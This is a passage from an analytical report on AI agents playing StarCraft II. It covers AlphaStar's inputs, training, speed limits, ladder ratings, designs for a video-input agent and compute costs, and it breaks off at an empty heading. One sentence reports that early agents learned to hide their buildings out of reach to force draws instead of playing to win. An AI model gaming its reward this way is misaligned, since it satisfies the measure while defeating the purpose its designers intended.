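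- Six players from the current top ten take part, two of each race. The organisers name them and two reserves in advance.
- Each player plays 125 counted games, which makes 250 per matchup and 750 in all. At ten minutes a game, this is about 21 hours of play per person, spread over three weeks.
- Four weeks before the match, the players receive at least 100 replays of the agent's games, and each plays 50 practice games that don't count. They may share what they find, and the referee releases new replays every day during the match.
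- Each player gets a fixed fee for completing all the games and a further payment for every win. The fee has to be large enough to make weeks of preparation worthwhile, and the payment per win gives players a reason to keep trying after a bad start.
- The agent passes if it wins at least 361 of the 750 games, which rules out a true rate of 45 percent or less, and at least 114 of the 250 in each matchup, which rules out 40 percent or less. It must also win at least 114 of the last 250 games played, so that early wins can't hide a late collapse. An agent exactly level with its opponents would pass roughly seven times in ten.
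- The match ends after 750 games, whatever the score, and neither side may stop early or extend it. Without this rule, a team could stop when its agent happened to be ahead, and even an agent that wins only 40 percent of its games has a two-in-three chance of leading at some point in a long match.

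## What agents have achieved with game data instead of video

DeepMind's AlphaStar was the first program to beat professional StarCraft II players, but it played from game data instead of screen video. That alone keeps its results from meeting the milestone, but they show how close an agent came to the best players without the added work of interpreting video.

### What AlphaStar received and how it acted

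The version DeepMind tested in summer 2019 received an overview map and a list of units from the game's raw interface, with the fog of war still in effect. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the list included some information that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, the time before a unit can attack again, and units hidden behind others in the picture.

A neural network turned this information into orders. One part of it compared the units on the list with one another, using self-attention, the technique with which language models relate the words of a text. Another part served as a memory, so the agent could still respond to a building it had scouted minutes earlier. The network then assembled each order from four choices:

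- what to do, out of several hundred types of action
- which of its own units should do it
- which place or unit to target
- how long to wait before observing the game again

The network made these choices in sequence, each depending on the ones before. Together they allow about 10²⁶ different orders at any moment.

AlphaStar couldn't respond to an event until its next observation, so its reaction time depended partly on how long it waited between observations. It waited 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds, then took about 110 milliseconds to process what it observed and act. If an attack began just after an observation, AlphaStar would typically respond about half a second later. If the attack began just before one, it could respond in about 110 milliseconds, faster than the 230-millisecond minimum in the strict rules.

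This version also had a camera restriction, but a looser one than a person has. AlphaStar got full details only of enemy units inside its camera window. It still got the exact type, owner and position of visible enemies elsewhere, which a person can see only on the minimap. It had to place buildings inside the window but could select its own units anywhere. Vinyals and colleagues say that, compared with people, it aimed less precisely inside the window and more precisely outside it, and that it didn't seem to exploit its extra abilities.

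Even this loose restriction made the game harder. In a test of agents that had only learned to imitate people, the version with a camera won 87 percent of its games against Blizzard's "elite" computer opponent, compared with 96 percent for the version without one.

### How DeepMind trained it

DeepMind began with imitation, training a network for each race to predict the player's next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the ladder. It then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 MMR. The resulting agents averaged 3,699 MMR on the ladder, better than 84 percent of players, before they had learned from any games of their own.

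The agents then learned by playing one another, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. When the reward arrives only at the end of a ten-minute game, it is hard to tell which of several thousand actions were good. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will also usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, so it may give them up before it learns to use them well. To address these problems, DeepMind kept the agents close to human play. It penalized them for diverging from the imitation network and, in some games, gave them extra reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a real player had.

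During training, the part of the system that estimated the chance of winning also used information from both sides of the map, which no player has during a game. DeepMind removed that part for real matches, so the milestone allows this training method.

The last ingredient was league training. An agent that practises only against its current self may learn to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore regularly saved frozen copies of its agents and kept them as opponents. The league had twelve learning agents of three types:

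- Three main agents, one per race, trained to beat everyone. They spent about half of their games on frozen copies, a third on current main agents, and the rest mostly on opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses. When one could beat all three main agents more than 70 percent of the time, or had run out of time, the system saved a copy and reset it to the imitation network.
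- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could handle.

Main agents met difficult opponents more often. The probability that agent A would face frozen copy B was

P(B) = f(A's win rate against B) / (sum of f over all the copies), with f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

The exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 1, if A wins 90, 50 and 20 percent of its games against three copies, it plays them in 7, 36 and 57 percent of its games, respectively. An opponent that A always beats is never chosen. This pushes the agent to fix its worst matchups, whereas training on the average win rate might let it ignore a rare strategy that beats it every time.

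Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each component contributed, using training runs shorter than the final league's 44 days, on one map with Protoss on both sides. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a program that does nothing scores 0 and Blizzard's elite opponent scores 603. Training without human data produced an agent rated 149, worse than Blizzard's "very easy" opponent. Imitating human games alone produced a rating of 936, and adding practice among main agents raised it to 1,540. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824.

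### The matches announced in January 2019

AlphaStar became famous after an earlier version beat two professionals from the same team, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5-0 each. DeepMind announced the results in a blog post, *AlphaStar*, on 24 January 2019. The matches took place in December 2018 on a single map, with both sides playing Protoss. This version had no camera restriction and could see everything outside the fog of war at once.

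The win over TLO is weak evidence because he was a Zerg professional playing Protoss, an unfamiliar race. According to Synced (2019), he prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss and described his level with it as "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of players. MaNa was a much better test because he specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. That ranking satisfies the lenient rule on opponents but doesn't make him one of the ten best players overall.

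Both men also faced a different agent in each game, so neither had much chance to find a weakness and use it again. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* reports that what TLO learned about one agent's habits was of little use against the next, which had different habits. DeepMind might reasonably call its collection of agents a single player with several strategies, since a human opponent can also change strategy between games.

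MaNa played AlphaStar again on the day of the announcement, in one live game against a new version with a camera restriction. He won with harassment that it handled badly. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts gives three possible reasons for AlphaStar's loss in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*: the camera made the game harder, the agent had trained too little, or all the agents had flaws that MaNa needed several games to find.

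Korzekwa favours the first two reasons. The new agent had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Those agents had won 94 percent of their training games against the less-trained agents that faced TLO. The new agent also seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. But he doesn't rule out the third reason, and one game isn't enough evidence to decide between them.

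The loss also shows that a rating earned mainly against other agents is a poor guide to results against people. DeepMind rated the camera version above 7,000 MMR on its internal leaderboard, almost level with the version that had no camera. The later version, which trained for longer under tighter limits, rated between 5,835 and 6,275 on the public ladder. Some of the difference may come from those limits and from having to play all three races.

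### The dispute over speed

DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's December wins to better decisions. It reported in a post that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

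Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, later said the team had limited AlphaStar to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds and 300 over a full minute. AlphaStar could therefore take up to 50 actions in the five seconds that decide a battle.

Korzekwa checked this against the recorded games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower than him both on average and in its fastest five seconds. But MaNa reached his peak of 615 actions per minute early in the game, by switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak of 495 in the battle that probably decided the game.

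He then looked at 15 tournament games between professionals, chosen to include especially fast players. In battle, they usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM over five seconds, and he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. One player won without exceeding 215 in battle. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in each of its five wins against MaNa, and six times it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds.

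Korzekwa concludes that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. He acknowledges that he isn't an expert player, that he judged by eye when a player was mainly fighting, and that his software misplaced some events by a few seconds. But these problems seem too small to explain the gap, and his count doesn't measure AlphaStar's better aim. The 5-0 score therefore doesn't show that the program could have beaten MaNa at a human pace.

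Tests with different action limits weaken the argument that AlphaStar would have beaten everyone if it had been allowed to act faster. In the shorter training runs, Vinyals and colleagues varied the limit that they later used on the ladder. Agents trained with the full limit reached 1,540 Elo, and those trained with half of it reached 1,536, but agents trained with no limit reached only 1,392. The researchers suggest that the unlimited agents may have spent their training refining their control of units in battle instead of learning a variety of strategies. The agents in all these tests played other programs, not people, and trained for a short time, so an unlimited agent with a full training run might still do better.

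### The ladder test of 2019

For the ladder, DeepMind cut the limit to 22 actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier figure. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October post on the new results, explains that one such action can include selecting units, giving them a command and choosing a target. The game's counter may record that as three actions, so the cap allows bursts of up to 792 APM by that count. Camera moves also counted toward the limit, although the game's counter ignores them.

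The cap is therefore looser than the 500 APM in the strict rules, but AlphaStar rarely used all of it. It averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, depending on its race, and its fastest moments reached 571 to 823. Its human opponents had similar averages and much higher peaks. As in the MaNa games, comparing peaks favors AlphaStar, because a person can produce a high peak by holding down a key to train a row of units. But Korzekwa looked at ladder replays in which people believed they had played AlphaStar, and the fastest burst he saw was 380 APM, outside battle.

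TLO, who had advised on the limits and is an author of the *Nature* paper, wrote in it that AlphaStar's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. His opinion is not independent, but the available measurements largely support it, and speed is a much weaker objection to the ladder results than to the December matches.

DeepMind played 360 ladder games in all, with agents from three stages of training. The final agents, one per race, each played 30:

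| AlphaStar's race | Games won | MMR | Ranked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% of players |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

The widely quoted figure of 99.8 percent covers all three agents. In Europe, about 60 players ranked above the Protoss agent, 125 above the Terran agent and 215 above the Zerg agent. Vinyals's estimate that 50 to 100 people could still beat the program fits the Protoss agent best. It may be low even for that agent, because he was estimating for the whole world and the European count leaves out players on the Korean ladder.

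The opponents had agreed to take part, and the games took place on four of the seven maps then in use. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the maps its agent had already trained on. Human players may also exclude up to three maps, so this was a small concession.

A more serious limitation is that the matchmaking system mostly didn't pair AlphaStar with top players. Based on the ratings and the number of wins, its typical opponent was probably rated between 5,700 and 5,900, while TLO was rated about 6,336. The test is good evidence that AlphaStar could beat ordinary Grandmaster players, but any estimate of how it would do against leading professionals is an extrapolation.

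The ratings are also less precise than the team seems to have expected. According to a form published with the paper, Blizzard and professional players considered 60 games enough to rate a new professional to within 50 points. Under Blizzard's rating model, the margin after 60 games against equal opponents is about 180 points either way, compared with 250 after 30.

Rating estimates for each matchup are even less precise. The Zerg agent won five of six games against other Zerg players, which on its own suggests a rating of 6,500, but only five of ten against Terrans, which suggests 5,531. With so few games, that gap of almost 1,000 points could be partly chance.

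People who studied the games found mistakes that strong players seldom make. Korzekwa describes replays in which the suspected AlphaStar accounts blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck and stuck to a failing plan. MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's October post, found the games compelling but said that as a professional he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. He and others might well have exploited those weaknesses in a longer match, as he did in January.

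### Its chances against the best players of 2019

Blizzard's rating formula can turn the ladder ratings into a rough estimate of how AlphaStar would have done against the best players, but it is hard to choose a rating for those players. The paper gives a rating for only one professional, TLO. He was rated above all three agents, and MaNa ranked higher still.

Adding the usual gap between a good professional and a leading one to TLO's rating gives one estimate of the best players' rating. Clem's 81 percent win rate in the group stages of the 2020 European championships corresponds to a gap of about 500 points under Blizzard's model. If TLO was roughly as strong as Clem's opponents there, the best players of 2019 would have had a rating of about 6,840. This is a guess based on a small sample from a different year, so the table also shows lower and higher values.

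| Opponent's MMR | Protoss agent wins | Terran agent wins | Zerg agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,336 (TLO) | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 6,600 | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| 6,840 (estimate for the best players) | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 7,100 | 7% | 3% | 1% |

The Protoss agent, the strongest of the three, would have won about one game in six against the best players. If its true rating was 250 points higher than measured, it would still have won only 29 percent of games. It would have won half its games only if the best players were rated 6,275 or lower, which is below TLO's rating. Before the paper came out, Korzekwa judged from replays and players' reports that AlphaStar was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but wouldn't be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

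AlphaStar would probably have done even worse against people who had studied its replays. David Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said at the time that the program was "not yet even close" to world-champion level.

### The games against Serral at BlizzCon

One report contradicts this account. AlphaStar may have beaten Serral in early November 2019 at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California. Korzekwa had called Serral the current top player weeks before.

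The score comes from a forum thread (franzji, 2019). One poster wrote that AlphaStar had won 4-1 with Zerg on both sides, and linked to two tweets by TLO. Another replied that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts, and a third thought that one of the players had been Protoss. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019) confirms that Blizzard had set up computers where visitors could play AlphaStar, which would explain the unfamiliar equipment, but it doesn't mention Serral.

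If the score is right, it is hard to reconcile with the ladder results. Against an opponent rated 6,840, the Zerg agent's overall rating would give it about a one in 100,000 chance of winning at least four games out of five. Using the 6,500 rating from its six games against Zerg players raises the chance to about 2 percent. Serral most likely played far below his usual level. Professionals rely on shortcuts they have practised for years, and a player without them loses much of his speed. Alternatively, DeepMind may have brought a stronger version, or the agent's ladder rating may have been too low.

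Even at face value, a 4-1 result is compatible with any true win rate from 28 percent to over 99 percent. The games were also probably played in an informal session, in one matchup, with no preparation by Serral. The result is a reason for less confidence in the estimates above, but it can't replace a proper match. DeepMind doesn't seem to have planned one, and Silver told reporters in October that the lab might rest at this point.

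### Other agents, and what the results establish

TStarBots, a learning program that Sun and colleagues described in 2018, played the full game before AlphaStar did. It defeated the cheating levels of Blizzard's computer opponent, but it chose among high-level actions that its developers had written by hand.

Several teams have since built agents that also use game data, among them SCC, TStarBot-X, DI-star and ROA-Star. A win by one of them over a top-ten player wouldn't meet the video condition, but it would be important evidence about playing strength. The results below show how far AlphaStar, a well-funded project, had come by the end of 2019. They don't rule out such a win, and later agents may have done better.

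| AlphaStar result | Input | Speed limit | Score | Video input? | Among the best players? | Won at least half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLO, December 2018 | Unit list, no camera restriction | 50 actions in 5 seconds | 5-0 | No | No, he played outside his main race | Yes, in one matchup |
| MaNa, December 2018 | Unit list, no camera restriction | 50 actions in 5 seconds | 5-0 | No | Only under the lenient rules | Yes, in one matchup and with faster control in battle |
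| MaNa, January 2019 | Unit list with camera restriction | Not published in detail | 0-1 | No | Only under the lenient rules | No |
| European ladder, 2019 | Unit list and overview map, with camera restriction | 22 actions in 5 seconds | 61 wins in 90 games | No | No, mostly ordinary Grandmaster level | Yes against these opponents, but an estimated 4 to 16% against the best |
| Serral, November 2019 (unconfirmed) | Probably as on the ladder | Probably as on the ladder | 4-1 | No | Yes, but on unfamiliar equipment | Yes if the report is right, probably in one matchup |

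## What video input changes, and how an agent could be built

AlphaStar received a list of units with their properties, so it didn't have to work out what was on the screen. A video agent would have to extract that information from the picture to make the same decisions, but some of it isn't shown there.

### What the game data contains and the picture doesn't

docs.rs' *Struct Unit*, a page of software documentation for the game's data, lists 46 fields for each unit. They include its type, owner, exact position, health and upgrade levels, and a tag that identifies the same unit throughout the game. The picture offers much less:

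| Information | In the game data | In the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Health | An exact number | A small bar, with the number only for a selected unit |
| Identity over time | A permanent tag | Nothing, because two soldiers of one type look the same |
| Overlapping units | A separate entry for each | One unit may hide another, especially when aircraft hover over an army |
| Cloaked units | An entry that includes the cloaking state | At most a faint ripple |
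| Upgrades | A level for each unit | Icons in a panel after a click on the unit |
| Everything outside the current view | An exact position for every visible unit | Coloured dots on the minimap |

The agent first has to recognise units. This is harder because the camera views the map at an angle, so the same unit looks smaller near the top of the screen than near the bottom. In a battle, explosions and other units also cover parts of the unit.

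The agent must also track units from one moment to the next. If two soldiers cross paths and the agent confuses them, it may send the healthy one to safety and leave the wounded one to die.

Memory matters more with video than with game data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on game data to imitate recorded games, and tested them against Blizzard's "very hard" computer opponent. An agent with no memory won 84 percent of its games, while one with the type of memory AlphaStar used won only 70 percent. An agent with a newer type of memory won 89 percent, but only with twice as much training. An agent given a complete list of visible units can apparently play at a moderate level using only the current moment. A video agent sees one small part of the map at a time, so without memory it would lose track of its army whenever it looked at its base.

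Finally, a video agent has to use some of its actions to move the camera. DeepMind reported that the AlphaStar agents that beat TLO and MaNa switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the two professionals, even though the agents could see the whole map. A video agent would need at least one camera move for each switch. That is only a tenth of a limit of 300 actions a minute, but people use a far larger share of their actions on the camera, probably because they also check places where nothing turns out to be happening.

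### How much video there is

A 1920 by 1080 picture with three bytes of colour per pixel takes up 6.2 megabytes. At 60 frames a second, that is about 373 megabytes a second before compression. Most of this is redundant, since the game advances only 22.4 times a second. A 12-minute game has about 16,000 steps, and one picture per step adds up to 100 gigabytes.

An agent can skip most of these steps when it decides what to do. Mathieu and colleagues kept only the moments at which the recorded player acted, which made each game 12 times shorter and cut an average game from 15,000 steps to about 1,250. This works well with game data because the tags show which unit is which after a gap. With video, the agent needs the skipped pictures to see where each soldier went. A sensible video agent might therefore use a small, fast network to follow units in every picture and a larger one to make decisions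 a few times a second.

### The research interface and its first agents

The software that DeepMind and Blizzard released in 2017 avoided most of this work. In its flat feature layers, every pixel covers the same area, so a unit is the same size wherever it stands. An agent sees slightly more at the front and slightly less at the back than a player does, and it can't exactly reproduce some of the actions in human recordings.

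Vinyals and colleagues played the game through these layers themselves and found that 64 by 64 pixels were enough for a person to select and control individual Zerglings, among the smallest units. The layers remain usable at this size because the software has already labelled the units, whereas a colour picture that small would be a blur. About 25 such layers contain roughly 100,000 values, a sixtieth as many as a full-size colour picture.

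The first release of the interface couldn't supply colour pictures. Later versions can supply them for the main view and the minimap, using the same angled camera as a player's screen, but they leave out panels such as the command buttons and the build queue. An agent that used this interface would have to receive the missing information as data, which breaks the video condition. To satisfy the strict rules, a team would have to capture the entire screen of the ordinary game and teach the agent to read its panels.

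Colour pictures also take longer to produce than feature layers. With feature layers and one action every eight steps, a ladder map ran at 200 to 700 steps a second, between 9 and 31 times faster than real time. Most of the running time went on simulating the game, so sharper layers added little time. A 3D picture with textures and lighting takes more work to draw, and a computer without a graphics card draws it slowly. MineRL's *Performance tips*, a guide for researchers training agents in Minecraft, warns that drawing the picture on an ordinary processor slows that game by a factor of two to three. The slowdown would differ for StarCraft II, but AlphaStar's training games also ran on ordinary processors.

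The first learning agents did badly even with the simpler input. Vinyals and colleagues tried three kinds of neural network, ran each 100 times with different settings, and trained them for 600 million steps at about 180 actions per minute. In the full game, none won against the easiest built-in opponent. When the reward depended only on the result, the most successful agent learned to lift its Terran buildings into the air and move them out of reach, which often delayed defeat until the 30-minute limit and earned a draw. When the reward was the game's running score, most agents left their first workers mining and built nothing.

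The researchers also made seven mini-games that each isolate one skill. The table shows the average score of the best of the three networks on each mini-game.

| Mini-game | Best learning agent | DeepMind's game tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a marked spot | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect minerals with two soldiers | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and kill scattered Zerglings | 49 | 46 | 61 |
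| Fight Roaches | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Fight Zerglings and exploding Banelings | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Gather as many resources as possible | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build soldiers from scratch | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents came close to the expert only in the simplest of the seven mini-games, and they matched or beat the novice tester in three. They did worst at building soldiers, which requires several steps in the right order and most resembles the full game. Poor recognition can't explain these failures, because the feature layers had already labelled everything. Planning over thousands of steps was hard by itself, and AlphaStar managed it only with human games, league training and far more computation. A video agent has to solve the same planning problem with worse information.

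### A recogniser in front of an AlphaStar-style player

The most obvious design turns the picture back into game data and gives the result to a player of the kind that already works. A team could build it in five steps:

1. It runs recorded games in software that produces the picture and the unit list at the same moment. Every picture then comes with the correct answers, at no cost in human labour. According to Mathieu and colleagues, about 20 million recorded games are public.
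2. It trains an image network to find each unit's type, owner, position and health, and to read the minimap and panels.
3. It adds a tracker that links the units in one picture to those in the next, gives each a substitute for the game's permanent tag, and stores its last known position when the camera moves away.
4. It passes the reconstructed list to the player, and translates the player's orders into clicks and key presses.
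5. It retrains the player on reconstructed lists, so that the player learns to cope with missing and mistaken entries.

Engineers would like this design because they can test each part separately. They can compare the reconstructed list with the real one, and after a defeat they can see whether the agent misread the picture or made a bad decision. The recognition task also looks manageable, because the game draws every unit from a fixed set of models and the images therefore vary much less than photographs do.

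Retraining the player is the hard part. AlphaStar's loose camera restriction still gave it exact data about enemies off the screen, which even a perfect recogniser couldn't recover from video. A player trained on complete lists of units would have to work with lists that had gaps and outdated entries throughout the game, and learn where to look and when. Even the loose restriction weakened AlphaStar's imitation agents, so a strict one would probably weaken an agent more.

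The list can also discard useful information about uncertainty. If the image network assigns a half-hidden unit a 55 percent chance of being one type and a 45 percent chance of being another, a list with a single type per unit makes the player treat a guess as a fact. The team could include the probabilities, but then the player would need still more retraining. AlphaStar itself would probably have lost most games against the best human players, so even if recognition is routine, reaching the milestone would also require a stronger player.

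### Learning everything from pixels

A single network could instead turn the picture into mouse movements and key presses without first making a list of units. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, would then train perception and strategy together.

The team would almost certainly begin with imitation. Recorded games include players' commands and camera moves, so the team could use software to redraw approximately what a player saw, then train the network to predict what the player did next. Mathieu and colleagues' dataset has 3.5 billion such moments. Stored as uncompressed full-size pictures, they would fill about 22 petabytes, so the team would have to compress them heavily or draw each one when needed and then discard it. The agents would then play one another in a league and be rewarded for winning.

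This design lets the network learn what matters in the picture. It can represent uncertainty about a half-hidden unit, and it may pick up clues that no engineer thought to list. Moving the camera is just another action, so the network can learn to point it wherever that helps it win. The design also suits the strict rules on controls, because the agent uses only a screen, a mouse and a keyboard.

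The weakness of this approach is that the agent's only reward is the result at the end of the game. That result already gives little guidance for learning strategy, and the agent must also use it to learn to tell a wounded soldier from a healthy one. AlphaStar's shorter training runs without human games went badly even though the agent could read every unit's health from a list.

Imitation helps, but an agent also has to play. The best agent that Mathieu and colleagues trained only on recorded games reached an Elo rating of 1,578, on a scale where the "very hard" opponent has 1,000 and the final AlphaStar has 2,968. Their agents had to master all three races, while AlphaStar used a separate network for each, but that can't account for such a large gap. A pixel agent would therefore also need an enormous number of practice games, and software would have to draw the screen images for each one.

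The team might be tempted to shrink the picture to reduce the expense. At a quarter of the full width and height, a soldier 40 pixels wide shrinks to 10, and a health bar four pixels high shrinks to one. An agent trained this way might play a sound general strategy but lose its battles. The team could reduce the problem by also training the network to predict the game's actual list of units during practice. This would give the network feedback at every step on what it sees, and the team could remove the prediction component before the match.

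### Teaching a video player from a data player

The third design separates the two kinds of learning. The team first trains a teacher with full game data, much as DeepMind trained AlphaStar. It then trains a student that sees only video. The student plays, and at each decision the teacher reads the game data for the same moment and works out how likely it would be to choose each possible action. Training then makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's by reducing

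D = Σ T(a) × log(T(a) / S(a))

Here T(a) is the teacher's probability of choosing action a, S(a) is the student's, and the sum covers all actions. D is zero when the two agree. Training one network to copy another's behaviour is called distillation. DeepMind used a measure like D to keep AlphaStar close to human play.

The student should choose the actions during these games. If the teacher chose them, the student would see only situations that a strong player gets into, and wouldn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. Once the student plays well, it joins a league and continues to learn from wins and losses.

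The student gets feedback at every decision instead of only at the end of the game, and the team can do most of the expensive strategic training without rendering images. One of AlphaStar's tests suggests how useful hidden information can be in training. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents won 82 percent of games against a fixed set of opponents when the part that estimates the chance of winning could see both players' information during training, compared with 22 percent when it couldn't. This is only indirect evidence for distillation, because the estimator judged positions and didn't choose actions.

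Distillation fails when the teacher acts on something the student can't see. Suppose that in one game out of ten, an enemy transport that the student can't see is approaching its base. The teacher sends soldiers home in that game and attacks in the other nine. All ten games look the same to the student, so its best imitation is to send soldiers home at random one time in ten. It then fails to defend against nine out of ten transports and retreats needlessly in a tenth of the other games.

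The student should check the base with the camera, but a teacher with the whole unit list has no need to look, so it never demonstrates this. League play might eventually teach the student to check, but only through wins and losses. A better remedy is to strictly limit the teacher to the camera view from the start, giving it exact data about units on the screen and only minimap dots for the rest. Such a teacher takes longer to train than AlphaStar did, but it still doesn't need rendered images, and the student then has little left to learn except how to recognize what is on the screen.

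With that change, distillation looks like the most promising of the three designs. A well-resourced lab would probably combine all three, though, starting with imitation, using the unit list as an extra training signal, and finishing with league play from video.

### How small errors decide a fight

Even a good recogniser makes mistakes and takes time, and in a battle these costs multiply. Consider twenty ranged soldiers under an agent with game data, against twenty identical soldiers under an equally skilled video agent. The calculation needs several assumptions:

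- The situation changes once a second, for example because a target dies, and the soldiers then need new orders.
- Until the right order arrives, a soldier is half as effective, since it still shoots at whatever is nearby.
- The agent with game data has AlphaStar's delays of about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, plus half of the average 370-millisecond wait between observations. The total is 295 milliseconds.
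- The video agent needs another 17 milliseconds to capture the picture, 50 to process it and 90 to check its reading over two more game steps. Its total is 452 milliseconds.
- The video agent's order is right only if it has correctly read a unit's type, health and identity. At 97 percent accuracy for each, all three are right 91 percent of the time.

A soldier's effectiveness is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (share of each second with the right order)

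For the agent with game data, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.705, or about 0.85. For the video agent, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.548 × 0.91, or about 0.75.

A simple model of combat, Lanchester's square law, gives an army's strength as the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. The square arises because a larger army both deals more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more soldiers. The winner's survivors are

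√(20² − 20² × 0.75 / 0.85) ≈ 7

The agent with game data destroys the other army and has seven soldiers left. It would have six left if its opponent had only the extra delay, and four if its opponent made only the recognition errors. If each of the opponent's readings were only 90 percent accurate, it would have eight or nine left.

The video agent would have won with 22 soldiers instead of 20, so the handicap behind its heavy defeat is small. A slightly better economy could supply the two extra soldiers, provided that the agent's errors don't weaken its economy too. The accuracies and delays are guesses, and in the model every soldier can reach every enemy, which is only roughly true in an open field.

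The milestone requires beating people, who also misread battles and react late. A 452-millisecond delay may not be a disadvantage against a professional who first has to notice the attack and move the camera. The example mainly shows that AlphaStar's ratings would be lower if it had to see the game through a recogniser.

### What AlphaStar's training cost

AlphaStar's final training run provides a starting point for the cost of a video agent. It trained twelve agents, each on 32 of Google's third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, for 44 days. Each of these 384 units has eight cores. If a unit's peak is 420 trillion operations a second and training used a third of that, the total is

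384 × (4.2 × 10¹⁴) × (3.8 × 10⁶ seconds) × 1/3 ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

Both the peak speed and the one-third are assumptions. The Register (2019) put the cloud price of one unit at $8 an hour, so 384 units for 44 days would cost about $3.2 million. DeepMind presumably paid less for its parent company's hardware.

The games themselves ran on ordinary processors. Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 games at once for each agent, on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. Twelve agents running for 44 days used about 53 million core-hours, which adds about $1.1 million at an assumed two cents per core-hour. The final run would therefore have cost an outside customer a little over $4 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

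### How much more a video agent would cost

Video adds the computation needed to process each picture. AlphaStar's twelve agents each learned from about 50,000 observations a second, and together they learned from 2.3 trillion over the whole run. The run's total computation works out to about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per observation.

ResNet-50, a common image network of moderate size, needs about 8 billion operations to process a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a full-size screen needs about 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations, and a screen of half the width and height needs a quarter of that. Training on a picture takes roughly three times as much work as one pass through the network. The agent also needs one pass per picture while playing. AlphaStar's system used each observation twice in training, so playing adds half a pass per use, for a total of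 about 3.5 passes.

With these assumptions, half-size pictures raise the computation per observation to about 4 times AlphaStar's, and full-size pictures to about 14 times. A network designed for StarCraft could probably need less computation, because large parts of the screen hardly change from one moment to the next.

Drawing the pictures costs less than processing them. If each agent's 50,000 observations a second include every observation twice, the twelve agents together need 300,000 new pictures a second. At an assumed 200 pictures a second per graphics card, that takes 1,500 cards, which would cost about $0.8 million for 44 days at 50 cents an hour each. The team would have to discard the pictures immediately, since storing every picture from one run at full size would take about seven exabytes (seven million terabytes).

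The hardest factor to estimate is how many more games an agent needs when it learns from pictures. The table uses three times as many in the middle case and ten times as many in the expensive one. The cheap case uses distillation, with a teacher that costs as much as AlphaStar and a student that needs a tenth as many observations.

For comparison, the table assumes 5 × 10²⁶ operations for a current frontier training run (one that trains one of the largest general AI models). Developers rarely publish this figure, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023 and several times 10²⁶ for the largest runs of 2025, so the assumption is probably low for 2026.

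| | Distillation, half-size pictures | All from pixels, half-size pictures | All from pixels, full-size pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, compared with AlphaStar | 1.1 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Computation, compared with AlphaStar | 1.4 times | 13 times | 140 times |
| Total operations | 3 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of a frontier training run | 0.06% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Neural-network hardware at 2019 prices | $4.6 million | $41 million | $450 million |
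| Processors for the games | $1.2 million | $3 million | $11 million |
| Graphics cards for the pictures | $0.1 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Total for the final run | About $6 million | About $46 million | About $470 million |

The best-funded labs can afford even the expensive case, and newer chips do the same work for less than the 2019 price. Finishing that run in 44 days would take about 22,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, again used at a third of that peak. Development could easily cost several times as much as the final run, because a team has to try designs that don't work. A stricter camera and stronger opponents might also require longer training than AlphaStar had, which the table doesn't include.

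Playing the match takes little compute by comparison. AlphaStar ran on a single consumer graphics card. Processing a full-size picture at every game step would add about 7 trillion operations a second, which a good modern card can handle.

The survey's definition of feasible allows a lab one year, and the final run would take only about six weeks of that in any of the three cases. The greater risk is that the first full run produces an agent that has learned to interpret the video but still loses to the top ten, leaving the team too little time to find out why.

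## Results from agents that do play from the picture

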